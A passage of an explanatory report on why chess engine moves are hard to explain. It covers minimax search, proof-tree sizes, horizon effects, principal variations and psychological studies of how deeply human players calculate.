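# Explaining chess engine moves: short forced lines, long-term quiet moves and the limits of words

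## How engines choose moves and what counts as explaining one

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move and a numerical estimate of which side stands better. Players at every level use engines to check their games, and the best engines are far stronger than human players. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading free engine, says its program is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware.

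Some engine moves are easy to explain because they win a piece after a few checks and captures. Others are quiet moves whose benefit appears only after more play than anyone can calculate, and these are often hard to explain. Engines offer little help because their output is moves and numbers. In a survey of explainable AI in chess, Björnsson (2024) argues that developers prioritized playing strength over programs that can explain their decisions in human terms.

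### Search and evaluation

The possible continuations from a position form a game tree, with a branch for each legal move. Its length is measured in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game and Black has 20 replies, which gives 400 lines after two plies. An engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some point and gives the final position of each line a score, called the evaluation. In this report, a positive score favours White and a negative score favours Black.

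A procedure called minimax uses these scores to choose a move. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to scores of +300 and −100. After B, the replies lead to +50 and +20. Black will pick the lowest score available, so A is worth −100 and B is worth +20, and White plays B. The +300 doesn't affect the choice because Black can avoid it. In a deeper tree, minimax works backwards from the final positions, giving each earlier position the highest value among its successors when White is to move and the lowest when Black is.

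Engines search one ply deep, then two, then three. A full search to a given depth misses nothing within that depth. For example, it finds a mate in five at depth 9, since the winner makes five moves and the loser four. But Stockfish's developers put the practical limit of such a search at depth 8 or perhaps 10, even at millions of positions per second. Their engine therefore discards most branches early (pruning), searches doubtful ones less deeply (reductions) and follows important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth (extensions). At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 examined the equivalent of about 1.5 moves per ply, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. As a result, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short mate that a full search would have found at a lower depth.

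Where a line stops also affects its evaluation. If the last move is a queen taking a protected pawn, a simple material count includes the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen one ply later. Engines therefore try to play out captures until they reach a quiet position, one with no check and no immediate win of material, before using the evaluation.

The unit of evaluation is the centipawn, one hundredth of a pawn. Originally a score of +100 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn, but engines with neural networks no longer tie their scores closely to material. Stockfish now scales its output so that +100 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, with nearly all games at 0 ending in draws. The free chess website Lichess converts centipawns (c) into a winning chance for people, with a formula that it checks against games between players rated 2300:

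Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

For c = 100, the exponent is −0.368, and e^(−0.368) is 0.692. Dividing 2 by 1.692 gives 1.182. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 50 gives 9.1. Adding 50 gives a winning chance of 59.1%.

Stockfish's 50% counts only wins, while Lichess's 59.1% behaves like an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win. The Lichess figure starts from 50% in an equal position, and *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, an analysis of about 4,500 recent games, treats it as an expected score. If nearly all the games that an engine fails to win from +100 are draws, its expected score is close to 75%, which is about 16 points above the Lichess figure instead of 9 below it. An advantage that is substantial between engines is therefore modest between people, which is one reason an engine's evaluation of a quiet move can seem out of proportion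 to anything visible on the board.

The same centipawn loss can also reduce a player's winning chances by different amounts. By the Lichess formula, a mistake that takes a player from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers them by 25 percentage points, while one that takes a player from +900 to +600 lowers them by about 6.

Along with the score, an engine prints its principal variation, the single line in which, by its own reckoning, both sides play their best moves. lucidar.me's *How to use Stockfish in command line* reproduces a search from the starting position to depth 10. After 977 positions the engine gave a score of 28 centipawns and this line, in which each item names a starting square and a destination:

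e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 e5d4 f3d4 g8f6 d4c6 b7c6 f1d3

The recommended first move had changed twice as the search deepened, from a knight move at depth 1 to the queen's pawn at depth 3 and the king's pawn from depth 4 on. An experienced player recognises the opening as the Scotch Game and knows what each side wants from it, but the output includes neither the name nor the aims. The *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) defines the protocol that engines use to pass results to other chess software. The protocol has fields for the depth, the score, the best line and even the refutation of a bad move, meaning the reply that shows why it fails, but no field for a reason. Labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant" come from websites, which derive them from the scores.

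### Two kinds of engine

Stockfish relies on speed. Its neural network is small enough to evaluate a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, and on the most powerful hardware the engine searches more than 500 million positions per second. Older engines used a formula that their programmers wrote by hand, with separate terms for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure, so a programmer could see which term had made the difference between two moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that most modern engines have kept the tree search but replaced the formula with a network, whose single number cannot be split into named terms.

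AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on the same principles, examine far fewer positions but spend far more computation on each one. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers set in training), according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) lists 191.3 million for BT4, a network from February 2024. *Chessformer* (2026) reports a search of only 600 positions per move for one set of Leela's training games.

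Such a network outputs a probability for each legal move, called the policy, and a prediction of the game's result, called the value. The engine uses both in Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly follows a line of moves down the tree, mostly choosing moves with a high policy or good results so far, until it reaches a new position. It then evaluates that position and uses the value to update the results of the moves that led there. Good moves accumulate visits, and when the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

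*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the BT4 network plays at grandmaster level from its policy output, without any search. Search still makes a network much stronger. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, an earlier Leela network rated 2292 on policy alone and 2858 with 400 search steps per move. With that gap, the version with search should score about 96% against the version without it.

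The two designs have also become more similar. The developers of Stockfish 19, the current version, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored. Stockfish's evaluation of a quiet position therefore comes partly from another network's evaluations, and neither program stores these as sentences or rules.

### Forcing, quiet, tactical and strategic moves

A forcing move is a check, a capture or a direct threat that leaves the opponent few acceptable replies. When a white bishop takes a knight on c6, for example, Black has to recapture or remain a piece down. A quiet move gives no check, captures nothing and makes no immediate threat. The move h2–h3 is quiet when the white king is on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and there is no enemy piece on g4. It gives the king an escape square in case an enemy rook reaches the first rank.

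"Tactical" and "strategic" describe how one justifies a move. A short forced line justifies a tactical move. The opponent has at most one or two acceptable replies at each turn, and the line ends in mate, a gain of material or some other clear result. For example, a white knight jumps to c7, where nothing can take it, and attacks both the king on e8 and the rook on a8. The king must move, and the knight takes the rook. A strategic move depends on lasting features of the position, or on a plan whose result comes much later. White might put a knight on d5 because Black has no pawn on the c-file or the e-file to drive it away. The knight may cramp Black's pieces for twenty moves without winning anything.

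A forcing move can be strategic and a quiet move tactical, although people tend to pair them the other way. For example, White may take the knight on c6 for a purely strategic reason. If Black recaptures with the b-pawn, Black will have two pawns one behind the other on the c-file, which cannot protect each other and may stay there for the rest of the game.

A quiet move can likewise be the point of a combination, a forced sequence that leads to a definite gain. In one example, White has a king on f6 and rooks on g1 and h1, and Black has a king on f8 and a rook on g8. White's g-rook takes the rook on g8 with check, and the king has to recapture. White then plays the other rook from h1 to h2. This threatens nothing, since White would have no mate on the next move even if Black could pass. But Black has to move, and the white king covers f7 and g7 while the rook covers h7 and h8. The black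 king can only go to f8, where the rook mates it from h8. The sequence takes five plies, and both of Black's moves are forced.

Players use the word "quiet" more loosely than this. *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021) shows Stockfish finding a mate in three that begins with a king move, f4 to g3, without check or capture. Many players would call that move quiet, but it threatens immediate mate with the rook, so it is forcing by the definition above.

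Strategy can also depend on tactics. Suppose White castles to bring the king to safety, leaving a pawn on e4 undefended. Black's king is still on e8, with nothing else on the e-file. If a black knight takes the pawn, White's rook moves from f1 to e1 and pins the knight against the king. If Black then defends the knight with a pawn, White attacks the knight again with d2–d3 and wins it. A commentator who mentions only king safety states White's purpose correctly but doesn't explain why White could leave the pawn undefended.

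### Three things called an explanation

The rook move to h2 also shows how differently people use the word "explanation". One explanation is the line rook to h2, king to f8, rook to h8 mate, which anyone can check on a board. But the line does not show that moving the rook to h3, h4, h5 or h6 would have worked equally well. A principal variation also gives only one reply at each turn, which is harmless here only because Black has no other reply.

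Another way to explain a move is to name a reason, such as that Black has to move and the only legal move allows checkmate. Players call this zugzwang. A reason can be true and still explain little. "The rook controls the h-file" is true after the move, but it was also true before, so it doesn't answer the contrastive question of why White chose this move instead of another.

The most demanding kind of explanation gives an idea that works in other positions. A student might learn that a waiting move can be stronger than a check when the enemy king has only bad squares left. The explanation has worked if the student then finds the right move in a different position, such as one with the king trapped on the a-file. Someone may follow the original line perfectly and still fail this test, while a strong player may pass it without being able to state the rule.

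All three concern why a move is good, which is different from how the engine chose it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela's network, reports that Leela ends its search by playing the move with the most visits. "This move had the most visits" is a complete and accurate explanation of the program's decision, but useless to a player who wants to know what the move does. Conversely, a grandmaster can correctly explain why a knight belongs on d5 without knowing anything about the network that chose the move.

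*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined Leela's internal activity square by square for signs that the network represents future moves without running a search. Such work may one day supply chess ideas that people can use, but its immediate subject is how the network works. This report is mainly about what would make the merit of a move clear to a person.

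The rook example suggests that quietness alone does not make a move hard to explain, since two sentences are enough to explain it. Its line is short, Black has one reply at each turn, and players already have a word for the idea. In the engine moves that puzzle experts, the line is usually long, the opponent has several playable replies at every turn, and no familiar concept fits. A commentator also has to put the point into words. Because these difficulties usually occur together, it is unclear whether the length of the line, the number of replies, the missing concept or the use of words makes a move hard to explain. If length is the cause, a forced line of thirty plies should be just as hard to explain as a quiet plan of the same length. Examples on a board should succeed where sentences fail if the cause is the use of words.

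## How much has to be shown to justify a forced line or a quiet move

To show that a move wins, White needs one good answer to every reply that Black might reasonably make. White's other options can be ignored. If Black has r reasonable replies at each of n turns, the proof contains r^n lines. With one reply at each turn, there is a single line, however long the play lasts. With three, there are 81 lines after four turns and 59,049 after ten.

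The number of replies therefore matters far more than the length of the play. In a forced line of thirty plies, Black has fifteen turns with one reply at each, so a reader has only thirty moves to play through. A quiet plan of the same length, with three playable replies at each of Black's turns, produces 3^15 lines, or 14,348,907.

Deciding which replies are relevant is part of the work. Black usually has about 35 legal moves, and a strong player dismisses most of them at a glance because they lose a piece, but each dismissal is a small proof. After a check, the rules exclude most of these moves, since every legal reply has to end the check.

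A program can search much deeper if it considers only a few moves per position. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes CAPS-II, an early program that looked only for ways to win or save material. It considered between 1.5 and 3 moves per position, which gives between 58 and 59,049 final positions at ten plies. It regularly reached that depth when the best programs of the day managed five. CAPS-II solved some problems with long principal variations but failed others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved. It played poor chess overall, partly because it had no positional knowledge.

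### The smallest possible proof

Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, studied how much of a game tree a program can safely skip. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives their formula for the fewest final positions that can establish a position's value. If every position has b legal moves and the search stops after d plies, the minimum is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

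where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For chess, b is about 35. At a depth of eight plies both powers are 35^4, or 1,500,625, and the minimum is 3,001,249 final positions. A search that skipped nothing would need 35^8, about 2.25 trillion.

The formula has two powers because an exact value needs two proofs, as Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1995) explain in *Best-First Fixed-Depth Minimax Algorithms*. One proof uses a single White move at each White turn and every Black reply to show that White can get at least a certain score. The other uses every White move and a single Black reply to each to show that White can get at most a certain score. When the two bounds are equal, that score is the exact value.

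In the earlier example, Black's replies to move A led to +300 and −100, and the replies to move B led to +50 and +20. White can guarantee at least +20 by playing B, and proving this requires showing both replies to B. The proof that Black can hold White to at most +20 needs only the −100 reply to A and the +20 reply to B. Both proofs use the final position worth +20, so together they need 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 final positions.

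Real chess is less regular than the formula. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) point out that two moves can both be good enough but need proofs of very different sizes. They compare a series of checks that wins the queen with a series of quieter moves that ends in a small positional advantage. The checks are easier to justify because they leave the opponent fewer replies to cover, and because a large gain makes it easier to show that the line reaches the required score.

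Different orders of moves can also lead to the same position, which a program needs to judge only once. In tests with the chess program Phoenix, this cut the smallest proof to about a quarter of its size at a depth of nine plies. But according to the formula, every two extra plies make the proof about 35 times larger.

The minimum also assumes that someone already knows which answers to give. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2025) notes that checking a known value still requires one move at one side's turns and all the moves at the other's. That averages √b moves per ply, or about 5.9 in chess, taking b as 35. Finding the answers can require many more. For the hardest win-or-loss games in the paper's model, where a search cannot tell in advance which moves are good, its formula gives about 18.9 moves per ply for the same b. Chess programs do much better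 because they usually try a good move first.

Modern engines no longer prove their scores, because they examine far fewer positions than the minimum a proof requires. At depth 50 the formula gives a minimum of about 8 × 10^38 final positions, while Stockfish's 1.5 moves per ply correspond to about 640 million. Counting repeated positions only once would reduce the first number considerably, but Stockfish does not try to search all the positions that remain. The quiet move it chooses is usually right, but the program contains no complete proof that anyone could put into words.

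### Refutations and best moves

A refutation is the same kind of proof with the sides exchanged. To refute a White move, Black needs one reply and then an answer to every White attempt to repair the damage. If a white queen takes a protected pawn, the refutation fits in a sentence, because Black recaptures and White usually has no way to win back the material.

Suppose instead that White advances a pawn and permanently gives up control of a central square. Black may simply put a knight there. To show that White now stands worse, Black has to answer White's attempts to exchange the knight and to open the position elsewhere, perhaps over twenty moves. A refutation is short only when it forces the opponent's replies, and many alternatives to a good quiet move have no refutation because they are only slightly worse.

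Showing that a move is the best one takes still more. In the eight-ply example, showing that the chosen move reaches a certain score takes 1,500,625 final positions. White also has 34 other moves, and for each of them Black needs a strategy that keeps White from exceeding that score. Each strategy takes 35^3, or 42,875, final positions, so all 34 take 1,457,750. The total is 2,958,375, nearly twice the number needed to show that the move is good. It would be higher still if the alternatives needed exact scores, but as Marsland notes, proving a move inferior takes less work than determining its value.

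A forced mate avoids this extra work. Nothing is better than mate, so White can ignore the other 34 moves. A line that wins a queen avoids most of it, since few alternatives could be worth more. But if the engine scores a quiet move at +40, any of the others might be worth +45, so each one needs checking.

### Where the lines end

Forced lines typically end in mate or with one side a piece ahead, and a beginner can confirm either by looking at the board. A quiet line may end with equal material and a score of +40. Showing 81 lines is enough to justify a move if they all end in mate, but if they end in small positional advantages, the reader still needs an explanation of all 81 final positions.

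Berliner observed that a move's properties alone seldom establish that it is correct, so some search has to verify it. For quiet moves, this makes the justification circular. Someone who praises a knight on d5 needs lines to show that the knight matters, but those lines end in positions that people judge by their properties, such as a well-placed knight. Forced lines avoid this problem because their final positions need no such judgement.

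Stopping a line after a gain of material is not always safe either, since a player who is a piece ahead may be about to lose the queen. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting errors the horizon effect. A program scores the board at the last ply of its search, so later events don't affect the score. It may therefore choose moves that delay a loss past that ply without preventing it.

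In Marsland's example, Black is bound to lose the queen because of a white bishop on the long diagonal. Black can put four pawns in the bishop's way, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them, which uses up eight plies. An eight-ply search can therefore end with the queen still on the board, and the program scores the position as if giving up the four pawns had saved the queen.

Checks have the same effect because the opponent must answer them. Hyatt (2006) explains in *What is horizon effect?* that a program with a trapped queen can keep giving check until the search runs out of depth. This is one reason engines search a ply deeper after a check.

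ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's thesis in which black pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. Any player sees this immediately, but it could mislead an early program that searched three plies ahead. The player's concept of a trapped piece summarised play beyond that depth. With quiet engine moves today, the player is at a disadvantage, because the engine's evaluation reflects something for which the player may have no concept.

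Current engines search much deeper than the programs Berliner studied, but every line that stops before the end of the game still has a horizon. If a commentator explains a small advantage at the end of a long engine line, that advantage may therefore be an error.

### What a principal variation proves

The principal variation leads from the starting position to the final position whose score became the score of the whole tree. It contains one of the 3,001,249 final positions in the smallest eight-ply proof.

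The line therefore shows where the engine's score came from, but not why Black rejected the other replies. If Black declines to take a pawn on move 12, the capture may lose to a forced mate or may be only five centipawns worse, and the printed line looks the same in both cases. Most engines can print lines for several first moves, but each line still shows only one reply at each turn.

The end of the line is also less reliable than the beginning. In a plain twenty-ply search, the first move has twenty plies of analysis behind it and the last has only one, apart from any captures that follow. Extensions and reductions change these figures, but the general pattern holds. Most engines print a new line whenever the principal variation changes or the search reaches a new depth, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for engine developers. The first few moves may stay the same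 from one depth to the next while the later ones all change, so a commentator's explanation based on the fifteenth move may no longer match the engine's line a minute later.

The printed line is sometimes too short because engines store the scores of positions they have already searched. When a search reaches such a position again, it can use the stored score without working out the moves that produced that score. Hyatt (2014) notes that the usual remedy, repeating the search, takes extra time, and describes a way to avoid almost all of it.

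Stockfish's developers made a similar fix in November 2014. Gary Linscott wrote in the change note, reproduced in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20141112-2116*, that the score of the line's last position now matched the reported score 99% of the time. A reader can therefore usually find the position that produced the score, but still has to use the engine to check every reply the line leaves out.

### How engines recognise forced play

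At a tournament in 1986, the programs Bebe and Lachex entered a long line in which each side had only one good move at every turn. Neither program's search showed who would come out ahead until they had played along the line, when both scores suddenly showed that Bebe was losing. Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* traces a new search technique to a discussion of this game. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) described the technique, which they had used in their program ChipTest. It needs no chess knowledge.

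A singular extension tests whether one move is much better than all the others. Suppose the engine has found a move worth +50 centipawns. It subtracts a margin, say 60, and searches the other moves to a reduced depth to see whether any reaches −10. If none does, the engine treats the first move as singular and searches it more deeply. Stockfish adopted a restricted form of this test in 2009.

Whether a move passes the test depends on its consequences. A quiet king move can be singular if every other move loses, and a check may fail if three other moves are just as good. The result also depends on the margin and the reduced depth, so a deeper search may find an alternative that the test missed. The Bebe game also shows that a forced line can be easy to follow even when it is hard to find. The line was too deep for both programs to find, but a spectator who played through it afterwards had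 only one reply to consider at each turn.

It also matters whose moves are forced. *Alpha-beta-conspiracy search* (McAllester and Yuret, 2002) counts forced moves separately for the two sides. For a proof of what White can achieve, it measures only how forced White's moves are. Black's replies affect the size of the proof, but its reliability depends on how many good moves White has. A mistaken score for one move does little harm if White has three good moves at each turn, but it can overturn the result if White has only one.

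Lambda search, which Thomsen (2000) proposed for games such as chess and Go, ranks threats by what would happen if the opponent passed. In chess, the most direct threat is a check, since White could take the king if Black ignored it. The next level contains moves that threaten mate by an unbroken series of checks, and the level after that contains moves that threaten to create such a threat. At each level, Black needs to consider only replies that stop the threatened sequence, and slower threats usually allow more of these replies.

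*Generalized Widening* uses a simpler count for a related search method: the number of consecutive moves one side would need to win. By either measure, a White knight on d5 that cramps Black's pieces is far from forcing, because White might need many free moves to win material. Forcing and quiet moves therefore differ in degree.

Thomsen's method guarantees a correct result only if the rules allow passing or zugzwang plays no part. It would miss the rook move to h2 in the earlier mating example, which works only because Black may not pass. A line can therefore be forced without a threat at every step.

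Experts can also know a result long before anyone proves it. In go-moku, where players try to get five stones in a row, Japanese professionals said many decades ago that the first player wins. Allis, Herik and Huntjens report that nobody had supported this claim with a tree of variations. They proved it by computer for two common versions of the game, with the help of a search based on threats.

Conspiracy numbers, which McAllester introduced in *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search* (1988), measure how much of a tree supports its score. A conspiracy number is the smallest number of final positions whose scores would have to change to change the score of the whole tree by a given amount. In the example with moves A and B, the tree is worth +20. Raising it to +50 requires changing only the worse of the two positions after B, from +20 to +50. Raising it to +400 requires two changes, because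 Black would otherwise choose the reply whose score had not changed.

When the number is one, a teacher can point to the single position that the verdict depends on. For example, a combination may work only because a rook covers one particular square. A sound quiet advantage can have a high number. If White has several good plans, the verdict would be wrong only if the engine had misjudged many final positions. This makes the verdict more reliable, but it leaves the teacher without a decisive position to show.

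The conspiracy number treats each final position as if its score could change independently. In real games, as Boige and colleagues stress, related positions tend to have related values. If an engine overrates a pair of bishops, it may overrate them in a hundred final positions at once, and a high conspiracy number is then falsely reassuring. Related values can also make a move easier to explain, because a single reason may account for a hundred lines that turn out well.

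### Following the engine until it wins something

Some players deny that quiet engine moves pose a special problem. The opening post of a Lichess forum thread, *You CAN understand the engine*, argues that an unclear advantage always turns quickly into a concrete one, usually material, if one follows the engine's line deep enough. It adds that a confusing line often depends on a single move the player has overlooked.

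The rules of chess support a strong version of this argument. They reward checkmate, so a well-placed knight is valuable only because of what it eventually helps White achieve. If a quiet move wins, White has a strategy in which every line ends in a win, usually after a gain of material. A player who follows the consequences far enough should therefore find something concrete.

This is correct for moves that win, but many good quiet moves do not win. A Stockfish score of +100 corresponds to only a 50% chance of winning, and most quiet advantages are smaller. Many of them end in draws without winning material. The benefit of a quiet move may be that Black has two adequate replies at each turn instead of six, which no single line can show.

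The thread's main example is also less quiet than it looks. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nh6 3.d4 f6, White exchanges the bishop for the knight on h6 and then takes the pawn on e5 with the other knight. Black's f-pawn recaptures. The white queen checks from h5, then takes that pawn on e5 with a second check, and the black king goes to f7. White has given up a knight for two pawns, and the white queen attacks the rook on h8. If White takes the rook at once, Black's bishop moves from f8 to b4 with check, which opens the back rank so that Black's queen can take White's on the next move.

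One participant's engine recommended 8.Nc3, a developing move that looks purely positional. Other participants worked out that the knight blocks a check from Black's bishop in advance. If White takes the rook and the bishop goes to b4, White is not in check and can take Black's queen. The knight move is therefore forcing because it creates a real threat, and a short line explains it. The example supports the claim that players overlook tactical reasons for engine moves, but it does not test the claim about long quiet plans.

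Even here the explanation is incomplete. One participant expected the reply 8...Bg7, which defends the rook, and nobody in the thread showed why White is still better after it. Another participant's engine preferred 8.Bc4+. That participant thought both moves were winning, but noted that the engine had not yet found a forced way to win much material after either.

A longer line would not necessarily help. Another reply in the thread objects that a deep analysis contains too many continuations for a person to go through. The engine's line shows White making progress against one defence, but not against others the reader might prefer. If Black gives up a pawn on move 25, the reader also needs to know why. Often the reason is that Black's other moves were worse, and showing this requires more lines.

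Players can learn more by trying each natural defence against the engine and watching what goes wrong. This works well when there are only two or three to try, but it explores only part of the tree, because players try only the defences they think of.

A complete demonstration can also fail to give a reason that a person could remember or use again. Suppose White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a5, Black has only a king on f5, and it is White's move. White pushes the pawn three times and gets a new queen on a8. The black king has eight legal moves at each of its two turns before that, so a proof that lists every line contains 64 of them. But the king needs five moves to reach a8 and has time for only three, counting the one that would capture the new queen. Someone could check all 64 lines correctly without noticing this comparison, which covers every line and which a student can use to judge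 the next pawn race.

r^n therefore measures the length of a proof that lists every line, and an explanation can be much shorter if the lines share a reason. In the pawn race, players found that reason long ago. After a quiet engine move, 59,049 lines may all succeed for one reason that nobody has named, or for many unrelated reasons, and we can't tell which by counting them.

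## How far people calculate and how hard engine lines are to follow

Someone checking a quiet move without an engine has to work through its lines in their head. They are limited by how many positions they can look at in the time available and by how long a line they can follow before they lose track of the pieces.

Psychologists have studied both, mostly by asking players to think aloud. In the best-known study, first published in 1946 and translated as *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), players talked through their choice of a move in an unfamiliar position without touching the pieces. A researcher can then count the positions a player mentions and measure the length of each line.

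Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, giving them one of de Groot's positions and up to 30 minutes. He divided them by Elo rating into four groups, from masters and experts down to class A and class B. Masters start at about 2200 on the Elo scale and grandmasters at about 2500. The weakest players in the study had ratings near 1600.

| Players | Number | Average depth (plies) | Deepest line, group average (plies) | Positions mentioned |
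|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Groot's grandmasters | 5 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 35 |
| de Groot's experts | 5 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 31 |
| Swiss masters | 12 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 58 |
| Swiss experts | 12 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 58 |
| Swiss class A | 12 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 57 |
| Swiss class B | 12 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 34 |

De Groot's grandmasters hardly looked further ahead than his experts, but they chose much better moves. On a scale from 0 to 5, the grandmasters' moves averaged 4.8 and the experts' 2.6. Among the Swiss players, average depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points. The longest line, 23 plies, came from a class A player, while no master went beyond 14.

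Gobet prints the full transcript of one expert, who mentioned 52 positions in 13 minutes. His longest line ran to nine plies and included six captures in a row. When he considered moving a rook to e1 or d1 to support his other pieces, he judged the move good without looking any further ahead. He finally chose a quiet pawn move, which Gobet graded 1 out of 5 because a capture would have won. This is only one player, but it shows how an average search depth can combine long lines of captures with quiet moves that the player barely calculates.

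Players also leave moves out. *Expertise in Chess*, a research review by Gobet and Charness (2006), describes a study by Saariluoma and Hohlfeld in which about 12% of the moves players considered in strategic positions were blanks, or skipped moves. A player might imagine a knight going to d5 and then a rook to c1, without giving the opponent a move in between. Blanks became more common when the researchers moved a key piece so that a combination no longer worked. In quiet positions, then, people partly plan a series of their own moves, and the number of plies they look ahead is a poor measure of how thoroughly they have tested the plan.

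### Searching deeper or recognising more

De Groot's results suggested that strong players choose better moves because they recognise more, not because they look much further ahead. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that De Groot's sample of five grandmasters and five experts was too small to reveal a difference in search depth. Studies with weaker players partly support Holding. Charness (1981) found that search depth increased by about half a ply per 200 rating points among players rated from 1284 to 2004.

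But Charness also followed one Canadian player for nine years, as the player's rating rose from about 1600 to 2300. At half a ply per 200 points, search depth should have increased by 1.75 plies, but he found no significant increase. Saariluoma found that the strongest players searched less deeply in tactical positions. Masters rated around 2200 searched 5.1 moves deep on average and looked at 52 positions, while the international master and grandmaster in his study averaged 3.6 moves and 23 positions. If these are full moves, the depths are about ten and seven plies.

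In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. The results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

Researchers can also interpret the same result in opposite ways. Chabris and Hearst found that top grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in normal games and 6.85 in rapid games, where they had about a sixth of the time. They saw the increase as evidence that search matters. Gobet and Charness reply that if search were the main source of skill, losing five-sixths of the time should have raised the blunder rate far more.

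Some of the most detailed evidence for deeper search comes from a game simpler than chess. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, searches ahead, drops moves that look poor and sometimes leaves out a feature. They measured planning depth as the length of the model's principal variation.

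Thirty people played five sessions, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

The fitted search depths were between four and six plies, more than the participants reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that their model often keeps searching after its choice of move has stopped changing, and that it plans later moves only loosely. They also found that stronger players were better at remembering the features the model uses. Quicker recognition may have let these players evaluate more positions and so look further ahead.

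Gobet makes a similar argument about chess. Recognition helps a player find good moves, which makes a long line easier to generate, but it also helps the player see when to stop. Gobet suggests that the class A player went 23 plies deep because he could not judge the positions along the way and had to continue until he reached a very simple endgame. A master would have recognised one of the earlier positions as winning.

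If this is right, a strong player who has no concept for the position at the end of a quiet engine line can't use this shortcut and has to search further. In a quiet position, each extra ply takes a lot of effort to search.

### What "beyond human calculation" means in plies

The number of positions a player has to examine depends on how many replies they consider. Suppose a player considers one move for White at each turn and three replies for Black. The first ply adds one position to the tree, and the next five add 3, 3, 9, 9 and 27, which makes 52 positions after six plies. The Swiss masters mentioned 58 positions on average, only slightly more than this search would require. Eight plies would require 160 positions, and twelve would require 1,456. At the masters' average rate of 4.8 positions per minute, these longer searches would take about 33 minutes and five hours, respectively.

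If each turn has only one reply, 58 positions would be enough for a line of 58 plies. Nobody in these studies came close to that depth, so something other than the number of positions must limit how far people calculate in forced lines. Players have to keep track of a board that changes with every move and know which move comes next.

A reasonable reading of the Swiss data is that most strong players can calculate a forced line for somewhere between 15 and 25 plies, but an open position with three playable replies for only six to eight. These limits are not fixed. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players more complex positions and found that search depth, search speed and the number of positions considered all rose strongly with skill. The values for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies, which suggests that de Groot's positions were too easy to show what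 masters can do.

But even examining ten times as many positions would not help much in an open position. With 580 positions, the player in the example could complete the tree to ten plies instead of six, which is still far short of a quiet plan of thirty plies.

Following a line that someone else has found is a different task, which Campitelli (2003) tested directly in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*. Players studied a position for 20 seconds. Moves then appeared beside the board in chess notation, one every three seconds, while the pieces stayed where they were. At intervals the players had to say what stood on each of six squares. Sometimes they had to return to an earlier point in the line, or start a new branch from there.

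The grandmaster answered 84% of the questions correctly, the international master 68%, the expert 43% and the class B player 24%. With only one player at each level, the exact figures mean little, but the spread is large. Some players said that after a new branch they had completely lost track of the position and remembered only the last few moves. When Campitelli replaced the pieces with geometric shapes that moved at random, the grandmaster's score fell to 34%, so his advantage depended mostly on knowing chess.

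An amateur who reads a long engine line in a book may therefore lose track of the position well before the explanation begins. Playing the moves on a board solves this problem but does not reduce the number of branches.

### Variation entropy

A line's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to follow. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) proposes a measure that also accounts for how clearly the best move stands out at each turn.

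He starts with the gap, the difference in centipawns between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. A player's resolution, D, describes how small a gap the player can detect. The chance of finding the best move is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/D))

The chance is 50% when the gap is zero and about 73% when it equals D, and it approaches 100% as the gap grows. Barthelemy sets the resolution at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts.

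The chance of finding a whole line, including the opponent's best moves, is the product of the chances of finding the move at each ply. Variation entropy expresses this as a sum in which each ply adds −log₂(p) bits, where p is the chance of finding that move. A move that is certain to be found adds nothing, and one with a 50% chance adds one bit. A line of eight plies has an entropy between 0 and 8 bits.

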